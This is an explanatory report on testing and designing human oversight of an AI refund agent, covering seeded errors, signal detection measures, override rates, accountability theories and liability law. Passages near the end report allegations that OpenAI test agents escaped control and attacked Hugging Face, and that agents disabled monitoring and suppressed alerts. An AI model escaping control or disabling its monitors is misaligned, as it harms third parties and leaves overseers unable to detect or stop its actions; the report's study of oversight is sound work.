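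The fake weapons that airports insert into X-ray images to test screeners have similar problems. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from their airport's system. About a third looked unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. If screeners learn to recognise such images, their hit rate partly measures how well they can tell that an image is fake.

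A seeded refund therefore needs an ordinary order history, a photograph that reviewers haven't seen before and a normal arrival time. The test team should keep its seeded refunds secret and change them regularly, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends for test sets in software security.

The operator in the staffing plan sees 120 refunds a day. Adding three seeded errors a day would provide 60 in 20 working days. They would make up about 2.4% of the queue, compared with Houston's target of 5% of casework.

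Seeding can also affect the performance it measures. People are more likely to miss targets when they are rare, and airports project fake weapons partly to make targets more common. The retailer's reviewers may be more alert during a test than before or after it. A catch rate from a permanent programme is therefore more useful than one from a single month of testing.

### Keeping seeded errors harmless

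A reviewer will approve some of the seeded refunds, so the payment system must recognise and cancel them. Each one can carry a marker that the payment software reads but the reviewer's screen doesn't show. The test team should try this with small amounts before the programme starts, and use a bank account the retailer owns in case the cancellation fails.

Seeded cases can affect records as well as money. Houston's laboratory kept test DNA profiles out of the national database and registered test fingerprints only in a local one, under false names. The retailer would likewise have to keep seeded cases out of its accounts, its fraud lists and any data the agent learns from. The invented customer's email address and telephone number should reach the test team, because a careful reviewer may write to ask for another photograph.

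A reviewer might also respond to a seeded error by halting all payments. Someone on duty should then reveal the test immediately, so that real customers don't have to wait.

### Treating reviewers fairly

Reviewers should know about the programme, its purpose and how the retailer will use the results, but not which cases are tests. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney advises injecting errors periodically and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team.

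Analysts at the Houston laboratory get a coffee-shop gift card for correctly identifying a hidden case and pay a $1 fine for a wrong guess. They must explain their reasons, which helps the quality team make later cases more realistic. The retailer could copy this, but should leave recognised cases out of the catch rate.

Individual results need particular caution. Under EU rules, airport screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. This is reasonable only if each screener has seen enough test images. If a refund reviewer catches six of ten seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 31% to 83%, so they may be as good as a team that catches 75%. The retailer should also count false alarms, because a reviewer judged only on catches can get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

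### Working out the two rates

Suppose the reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors. Their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. (This is a Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest textbook formula for small samples.)

An average catch rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the test contained 20 wrong amounts, 20 duplicate refunds and 20 misapplied policies, and the reviewers caught 19, 18 and 8, respectively. They caught only 40% of the misapplied policies, with an interval of about 22% to 61%. If half of the agent's real errors were misapplied policies and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, the expected catch rate in normal work would be 66%, not the 75% average from the test.

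Seeded errors don't reveal false alarms, as *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* acknowledges. The specialist can find false alarms by re-examining the real refunds that reviewers rejected, mixed with some they approved to hide the earlier decision. If the reviewers saw 500 correct decisions and rejected 25 of them, the false alarm rate is 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 7%.

Now suppose these reviewers performed equally well on all 1,000 refunds a day:

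| | Agent was wrong | Agent was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reject | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Reviewers approve | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The reviewers reject 6.4% of cases, and only 23% of the cases they reject (15 of 64) contain real errors. If every rejection were final, the retailer would have 54 wrong decisions a day instead of 20. The reviewers catch three-quarters of the errors but still fall short of the pass mark, because their catch rate is only 15 times their false alarm rate.

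### Ability and readiness to reject

A reviewer can raise the catch rate simply by rejecting more cases. Signal detection theory separates this readiness to reject from the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI.

In this theory, each case gives the reviewer some impression that something is wrong. The impression is stronger on average for wrong decisions, but the two groups overlap, since an honest claim can look suspicious and a fraud can look ordinary. The reviewer rejects every case above a certain threshold. Ability is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. Its symbol is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

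d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For the refund reviewers, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.3. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong decisions equally often has a d′ of zero, however many cases they reject.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) examines this problem in AI-assisted decisions. Suppose another, stricter reviewer catches 95% of errors but has a 25% false alarm rate. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong decisions, this reviewer would also be 85% accurate and have a d′ of 2.3. But at the agent's real error rate, this reviewer would make 246 wrong decisions a day, compared with 54 for the others. This reviewer needs to know how rarely the agent is wrong and what the consequences of a false alarm are, rather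 than have more training in fraud.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. If a missed error and a false alarm cost the same, reviewers with a d′ of 2.3 should reject only the most suspicious refunds. They would catch about 30% of errors and wrongly reject 0.2% of correct decisions, leaving about 16 errors a day. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm, they should be stricter, catching about 68% of errors and wrongly rejecting 3.3% of correct decisions. The retailer therefore has to estimate these costs before it can tell reviewers how strict to be.

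A small test may produce a rate of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one case to the total. A reviewer who catches all ten seeded errors then has a rate of 10.5 ÷ 11, or 95%.

The d′ formula also assumes that impressions of wrong decisions vary as much as impressions of correct ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this assumption fails in airport screening. When they told 31 professional screeners to report more bags as suspicious, d′ fell, although the screeners' ability should not have changed. This is probably because some weapons are much harder to see than others. Refund errors also vary greatly in how hard they are to spot, so d′ may be misleading for them too.

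Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a related measure, dₐ, with a slope s of 0.5:

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

The refund reviewers score about 1.9 on this measure. If it describes them better than d′ does, they would catch about 53% of errors after reducing their false alarms to 0.2%, rather than the 30% that d′ predicts. The retailer can find out which prediction is closer by asking the reviewers to be stricter and repeating the test.

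### What an override rate can prove

The refund reviewers override the agent in 6.4% of cases. Someone who rejected 6.4% of refunds at random would have the same override rate but catch only 6.4% of the errors, about one a day instead of the reviewers' 15. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the difference.

If the retailer knows how often the agent is wrong, it can still use the override rate to show that oversight is weak. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of decisions they override. If 2% of the agent's decisions are wrong and reviewers override only 0.5% of its decisions, they catch at most a quarter of the errors.

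In Poland, clerks could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. If the algorithm was wrong about 0.5% of people, the clerks could have corrected every error, but if it was wrong about 10%, they corrected less than a tenth of them. Without an independent measure of the algorithm's errors, we can't tell from the override rate what share the clerks corrected.

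The better evidence against the Polish arrangement is the overwork, poor training and pressure from managers that the EDPS described. A test with seeded errors could have shown how much these problems mattered. An expert panel would have had to agree on the correct category for each person in the test, which is harder than identifying a duplicate refund.

### Warning signs

Records from everyday work, such as the override rates and response times that IMDA recommends tracking, can show where to test next, though any warning sign in them can have an innocent explanation.

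| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few seconds per case | The reviewer isn't reading the evidence | The case is simple, or the reviewer studied several cases before deciding them together | Compare the time with what a competent person needs to open and read the file |
| Near-total approval | The reviewer accepts everything | The agent is nearly always right | Compare rejections with the agent's measured error rate, and seed errors |
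| Fewer rejections late in a shift | The reviewer is tired | Easier cases come later in the queue | Seed equally difficult errors at random times of day |
| Nobody has used the stop function | Staff fear blame, don't know how to use it or receive no alarm | Nothing has happened that required a halt | Hold an unannounced drill |

**Seconds per case.** The best-known example of very short reviews comes from Cigna, a US health insurer. The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for treatments that were not on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process speeds up payment for routine procedures and denies nobody care because the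 review takes place after treatment. Patients sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of the legal claims in one class action and let others proceed.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim could mean that a doctor spent a minute checking a batch of 50. That might be enough time to confirm that the software had compared the codes correctly, but not to read 50 patients' records. The figure is therefore strong evidence that the doctors did not assess each patient's medical need. Finding out how many refusals were wrong would require independent doctors to review a sample of claims in full.

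**Approval rates.** Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts, but this alone is weak evidence of careless review, since even a reviewer who never rejects anything may have seen no errors. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a batch of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no errors (0.98⁵⁰), but a batch of 200 has less than a 2% chance.

An average can also combine careful and careless reviews. The ICO's *meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up candidates with high scores but rubber-stamps the rejection of those with low ones. The regulator counts those rejections as solely automated decisions. The retailer should likewise examine payments and refusals separately, since a reviewer may study every large payment but approve every refusal without checking it.

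A small test can confirm that reviewers' performance declines over a shift only if the decline is large. If reviewers catch 25 of 30 seeded errors in the morning and 20 of 30 in the afternoon, the difference could easily be chance. The retailer could run the test for another month, or shorten the afternoon session anyway, since this costs little.

**Use of the stop function.** A drill should measure the whole time from the fault to the halt, because the longest delay can come after someone has opened the alert. Pistillo and colleagues divide this time into the time until an alarm, the time until someone looks and the time until they fix the problem. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent's run.

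### After a failed test

The retailer first needs to know why reviewers missed the errors. It can ask them to decide similar cases without seeing the agent's decisions. If they still decide wrongly, they probably lack knowledge or evidence. If they decide correctly, the cause is more likely to be automation bias or haste. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, because high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency.

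**Reducing the volume** of cases gives reviewers more time for each one, and selecting cases better makes each rejection more likely to be right. In the earlier attention budget, the reviewer saw 140 refunds, of which ten were wrong. At a 75% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the reviewer would catch between seven and eight errors and wrongly reject between six and seven correct decisions. That slightly reduces the total number of errors, whereas reviewing all 1,000 refunds at the same rates would add 34 errors a day. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that, at high volume, auditing a sample of an agent's work within firm limits catches more errors than approving every action, but no experiment has tested it.

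**Moving the checkpoint.** If reviewers miss misapplied policies because each refusal looks reasonable, the specialist can examine the agent's method for that type of claim before the agent handles any more. If false alarms are the main problem, a rejection can put the refund on hold until the specialist decides, instead of settling it. Reviewing 64 rejections a day at five minutes each would take the specialist more than five hours, but the staffing plan allows two.

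A reviewer who doesn't know consumer law may improve with training, but the retailer should send refusals to the specialist until a new test shows that the training worked. Replacing a reviewer won't help if everyone on the team misses the same errors.

The retailer should add an automated search for earlier refunds by item, which would catch the second payment for the torn coat without relying on anyone's attention. Where the retailer can write a simple rule for this, the rule is better than another AI model, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment with programs written by twelve models, in which a majority vote among five improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The retailer should also test the new check with seeded errors, and watch whether reviewers become less careful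 once they have it.

If neither reviewers nor any other control can catch a serious error, the agent should lose permission to perform that action. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as returning to manual decisions while developers fix the fault. The retailer could let the agent keep paying small claims while staff decide every refusal above €1,000. This costs more, but adding a reviewer who can't see the fault would not make the refusals safer.

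The retailer should then repeat the test with new seeded errors, because reviewers may remember the old ones. It should also repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model or new staff join, because a catch rate applies only to the agent, screen and team tested.

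## Settle who answers for the agent's actions

The retailer may learn from a test that its reviewers miss most misapplied policies. When one of those mistakes costs someone money, the design of the oversight affects who has to explain it and who has to pay. If the refund process has only an approval box, the log records the reviewer's name beside each payment, but not that a manager allowed 29 seconds per case or that the developer left earlier payments off the screen. An investigator who starts from the log will reach the reviewer first and may not look further.

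### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a moral crumple zone, in which a person with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the system at that person's expense. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the structure of a system and the press coverage of an accident can both direct attention to the nearest operator.

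One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators thought too much water was flowing through the system and shut off the pumps that were still supplying it. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators relied on another reading, which was wrong. A clogged pipe involved in the accident had also caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

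Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that they took the blame while the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped their working conditions largely escaped it. Her concept of a "moral crumple zone" does not specify how little control a person must have to count as one, so someone could use it to excuse any careless operator. A fair investigator would ask what a competent person could have done with the same information, time and authority.

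### Oversight that makes a flawed system acceptable

Ben Green argues that oversight rules can create this problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Because these overseers are still formally in charge, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm without fixing it, and the agency and its supplier can blame the overseers when the algorithm does harm.

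Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The agency would then have to open this justification to public review, and it could go ahead only after democratic approval.

His first claim is too strong as a general rule. Beck's participants rejected 82% of figures with a wrong digit, so people are good at catching some errors. A safer claim is that policymakers should not assume oversight is effective without testing it. The second claim is harder to prove, because it requires knowing what an agency would have done if it couldn't promise human oversight. Some agencies might have rejected the algorithm, and others might have used it with no human check.

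### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the automated system failed. She also had to monitor diagnostic messages on a screen in the centre of the dashboard and mark events for later review.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not assign fault or blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in an emergency, and relied on the operator to do so. Uber had also switched off the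 collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash, and the NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also cited the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of vehicle testing and the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

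Five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Streetsblog, a transport news site. Managers could have checked on operators by watching recordings from a camera inside the car, but rarely did.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation.

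The case only partly fits Elish's concept. Vasquez had a view of the road, a steering wheel, a brake and probably enough time to react, which gave her far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Looking at a phone was also an obvious breach of her duty. But Uber had left her alone with a monotonous job, removed the automatic braking that might have compensated for a lapse, and rarely checked whether operators were paying attention. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber should have expected it. Even so, only Vasquez was convicted in the criminal case.

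Green's argument is about governments, but part of it applies here too. Having an operator in the driver's seat made it seem acceptable to use public roads to test a car that could not make an emergency stop by itself. Uber still faced some consequences. It settled with members of Herzberg's family, and the NTSB publicly criticised it. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while Uber's own system was driving.

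US law prohibits the use of an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident it covers. This helps investigators concentrate on causes, but it means that even the best public account of a company's failings does not determine what the company owes in damages.

### A case without a safety driver

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had the job of approving each action, so no one held a role like that of the operator in Tempe. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days.

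California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight or the safeguards it puts in its public products. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack.

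Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua, the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of the incidents.

The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay restitution and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost the two defendants $400,000 in total. If it counted one per misled customer, the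 sum could be far larger.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling, so the allegations remain unproven.

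The NTSB treated company supervision as a contributing cause in Tempe, while in the California case it is the main issue. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and asks what OpenAI knew, what it promised and how it monitored the tests. This focus on the company avoids making one employee a moral crumple zone, but makes it harder to find out who made the important decisions. Besides the two companies, the complaint names 100 unidentified defendants, a common device in California for adding people or organisations later.

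### Answering without being at fault

Both cases depend partly on whether someone was at fault. Baum and colleagues propose a form of responsibility that doesn't depend on fault, which they call strict moral answerability. Under it, the person who sets an agent's normative agenda must answer for its conduct even if that person did everything properly. The idea builds on earlier work by one of them, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener.

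Baum and colleagues begin with the duties that come with a role. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon must guard against harm during an operation. Someone who delegates work to an agent has similar duties, and fulfils them by writing the agenda, inspecting the agent's conduct and revising the agenda. Baum and colleagues then adopt the legal philosopher Antony Duff's principle that what people must answer for depends on what they had a duty to guard against beforehand.

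The manager's responsibility for a wrong refund therefore depends on whether the agenda protected the interests that the manager's role required it to protect, and whether the inspections were adequate for the risk. It does not depend on whether the manager foresaw or controlled that particular payment, because the manager deliberately gave up such control by letting an agent decide 1,000 requests a day.

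To answer, in this sense, is to give reasons, which is different from accepting blame. Suppose the agent has refused a customer's €2,000 claim. The manager could reply in several ways:

- justify the refusal, by showing that it was correct
- excuse it, by admitting that the agenda was inadequate but showing that nobody could reasonably have known
- show that the harm was outside what the manager's role required them to guard against
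- deny that the agent caused the harm
- acknowledge the wrong and apologise.

The manager is open to blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

The people entitled to an answer are those whose interests the agenda was supposed to protect. They keep that right even when nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did, so the retailer could not dismiss the customer by saying "the system decided".

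The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to strict answerability because he thinks people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it, which nobody has if the harm was unforeseeable. Kiener distinguishes two kinds of opportunity in a reply that Baum and colleagues adopt. For example, a manager may have had no chance to stop one fraudulent refund but did have an earlier chance to take precautions against fraud in general.

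This reply is convincing when a familiar kind of harm happens in an unexpected way, such as a new trick for getting paid twice. It is weaker for a kind of harm that nobody had imagined, because there were no precautions to take. Baum and colleagues limit answerability to harms that the role required the person to guard against, so what a person must answer for depends heavily on how broadly the organisation defines the role.

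If the retailer names an answerable manager who cannot change the budget, the staffing or the software, it has only moved the moral crumple zone up a level. According to Baum and colleagues, the answerable person's duty includes deciding whether to deploy the agent at all, and postponing its use if nobody can oversee it properly. The retailer should therefore name someone with the power to make those decisions.

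### Four failures

Baum and colleagues identify four ways in which this kind of oversight can fail, each of which points to someone who must answer:

- **Specification failure.** The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable for the job. The person who wrote it must answer.
- **Translation failure.** The agenda is adequate, but the system does not turn it into a form the agent can use. The developer must answer.
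- **Compliance failure.** The system has the agenda in usable form, but the agent does not follow it and the technical controls do not hold it to the agenda. The developer must answer.
- **Inspection failure.** Nobody properly compares the agent's conduct with the agenda. The person responsible for inspection must answer if they were careless or skipped it, but the developer must answer if the system made the records impossible to read in a useful way.

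Harm can also occur without any of these failures. A fraudster may succeed even when the agenda was reasonable and the inspections were careful. The manager must then explain what happened but deserves no blame. Under other theories, there could be nobody responsible for the harm, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Several people may have to answer for the same harm. Baum and colleagues argue that holding one person more responsible does not make the others less so. If poor software and a careless inspection both contributed to a wrong refund, the developer and the manager each owe a full explanation. In practice, someone still has to decide whom to ask first and keep each from waiting for the other.

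This account does not determine who must pay compensation, which remains a question for the law.

### Luck and the appearance of control

One objection is that luck decides who ends up in trouble. Suppose two retailers write equally careful agendas, and a new kind of fraud reaches only one of them. Afterwards, that retailer's directors may call its agenda inadequate, although they would have praised it a week earlier.

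Baum and colleagues accept that their approach changes where luck matters but doesn't remove it. They reply that both managers must answer for their agents' conduct, whether events go well or badly. Luck affects whether a manager's answer is a justification, an excuse or an admission of fault. A manager who could not have foreseen the new fraud has an excuse, so bad luck does not automatically lead to blame. But in practice people seldom demand an explanation when nothing has gone wrong, so the unlucky manager will still face more questions. Directors could reduce this difference by also asking managers to explain their agents' conduct in ordinary months, and by judging each agenda on what its author could have known when writing it.

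The other objection is that oversight may create only an illusion of control. A retailer could file a monthly report that nobody reads and cite it as proof of supervision. Baum and colleagues reply with three features that should make this pretence easier to detect. A real agenda gives reasons as well as rules. A real inspection compares patterns across many decisions with that agenda. The manager also remains answerable even if the paperwork is complete.

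They concede that none of these features prevents the illusion. Evidence from outside the paperwork, such as a seeded-error test or a revision the manager made after an inspection, is harder to fake.

### What the law requires

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else, such as the person who reviewed the AI's actions, was partly at fault.

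In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, note that the directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product for no-fault liability. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes the product was defective.

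The directive would rarely help with a wrong refund. Only individuals can claim, so it gives the retailer no remedy against the developer. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. It might apply if the agent told a customer to switch on a heater to prove that it was faulty, and the heater burned the customer's hand.

A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused has a simpler claim, because the retailer sold the goods and owes the refund under the contract and consumer law, regardless of who or what made the mistake. The retailer may then try to recover its loss from the developer under the contract between them. Employment law in many countries limits how much the retailer can recover from a reviewer.

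US federal law may change too. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. Such a liability clause would be more relevant to a company in Hugging Face's position than to most refund customers, who already have a contract with the retailer.

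### One wrong refund, four explanations

Suppose the retailer discovers that it has paid the second refund for the torn coat. The payment looks the same whichever of the four failures caused it, so the retailer needs records to identify the cause.

In the first case, the agenda did not mention items with an earlier refund. This is a specification failure, and the manager who approved the agenda must explain the omission. The manager may have a good excuse if the fraud was new, but not if the refunds specialist had warned about it in writing three weeks earlier.

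In the second case, the agenda required the agent to pass on any item with an earlier refund, but the developer's software turned this into a search by email address. The developer must explain why the software mistranslated the requirement. If the developer disclosed this limit in its instructions for use, the manager must also explain why the retailer relied on the search anyway.

The third case is a compliance failure. The agent searched by item, found the earlier refund and paid anyway. The developer must explain why the agent ignored the rule and why no technical control stopped the payment.

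In the fourth case, the agent had been making the same mistake for a month. One duplicate was among the records the specialist was supposed to read, but nobody acted on it. If the specialist had time to read it and didn't, the specialist must explain why. If the manager had moved the specialist to other work that week, the manager must explain the inspection failure. If the record said only "no earlier refund found" and did not show which search the agent had run, the developer must explain the omission.

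| Failure | Records that establish it | Who knew, or should have known | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda in force on the day, with its author and date; earlier fraud reports and written objections | The manager, from the date of the first warning | The manager, by adding a rule |
| Translation | The agenda beside the software settings and the search that the agent ran; the developer's instructions for use | The developer; also the retailer, if the instructions disclosed the limit | The developer, by changing the search; the retailer, by checking repeated items another way |
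| Compliance | The search result and the payment order, with times and the model version; a log of the technical controls | The developer, if tests or other customers had revealed the fault | The developer, by correcting the agent or blocking such payments |
| Inspection | The sample assigned, who opened each record and for how long; findings and later changes to the agenda; staff rotas | The specialist, if the record showed the fault; the manager, if inspections were overdue | The specialist, by reporting it; the manager, by providing time; the developer, by making the record readable |

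More than one row may apply. A faulty search can go uncorrected for a month only if inspections also fail to reveal it, in which case both the developer and the retailer have a failure to explain.

The reviewer who approved the payment should be assessed separately, based on what they could see and do at the time. The retailer should keep a copy of what the reviewer's screen displayed and record the time available for the case and the reviewer's permissions that day. If the case file showed the earlier refund and the reviewer had three minutes and the authority to decline, it is fair to ask why they approved the payment. If the screen showed only an amount and an order number, the reviewer has little to explain, and the questions should go mainly to the people who designed the process.

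In all four cases the retailer bears the €180 loss at first. It can demand the money back from the customer, especially if it can prove fraud. It can claim against the developer for a translation or compliance failure only if their contract allows this, so it should agree on those terms before deploying the agent. The contract should also entitle the retailer to the developer's records, because without them the retailer may not be able to show which failure occurred.

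### Keeping records that can settle the matter

Jenkins and colleagues report the conclusions of a three-day workshop with 30 experts in March 2026. They argue that records can help assess liability only if they show who controlled each part of the work, what evidence was available and when someone could have intervened. A log of the agent's actions covers only some of this. Another company may also hold the log, since one agent can combine a model, tools and data from several suppliers. Written descriptions of the system are often out of date, because developers change the software without updating them.

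The agent should not be able to alter the evidence. According to Boone, Bonta points in the California case to an OpenAI report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring and suppressed its alerts. The retailer can reduce this risk by having the payment system and the bank keep their own records, which the agent cannot write to.

Detailed records also intrude on privacy. A complete file on the torn coat would include the customer's address, bank details and photograph, as well as how long the reviewer looked at each page. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layers of records with different access rights, and separate retention rules for routine data and for evidence that a regulator might need. The operator could see the case file, for example, while only an investigator could see the reviewer's timings.

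The retailer has to decide how long to keep each layer. The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems would be too short for many disputes, since EU consumers are protected against faulty goods for at least two years. The retailer could delete photographs and reviewers' timings from undisputed cases after a few months, but keep every version of the agenda, the software settings and the inspection findings for several years. These longer-kept records take up little space and contain little personal data. If a customer complains or an auditor finds a fault, the retailer should keep the whole file until the matter is closed.
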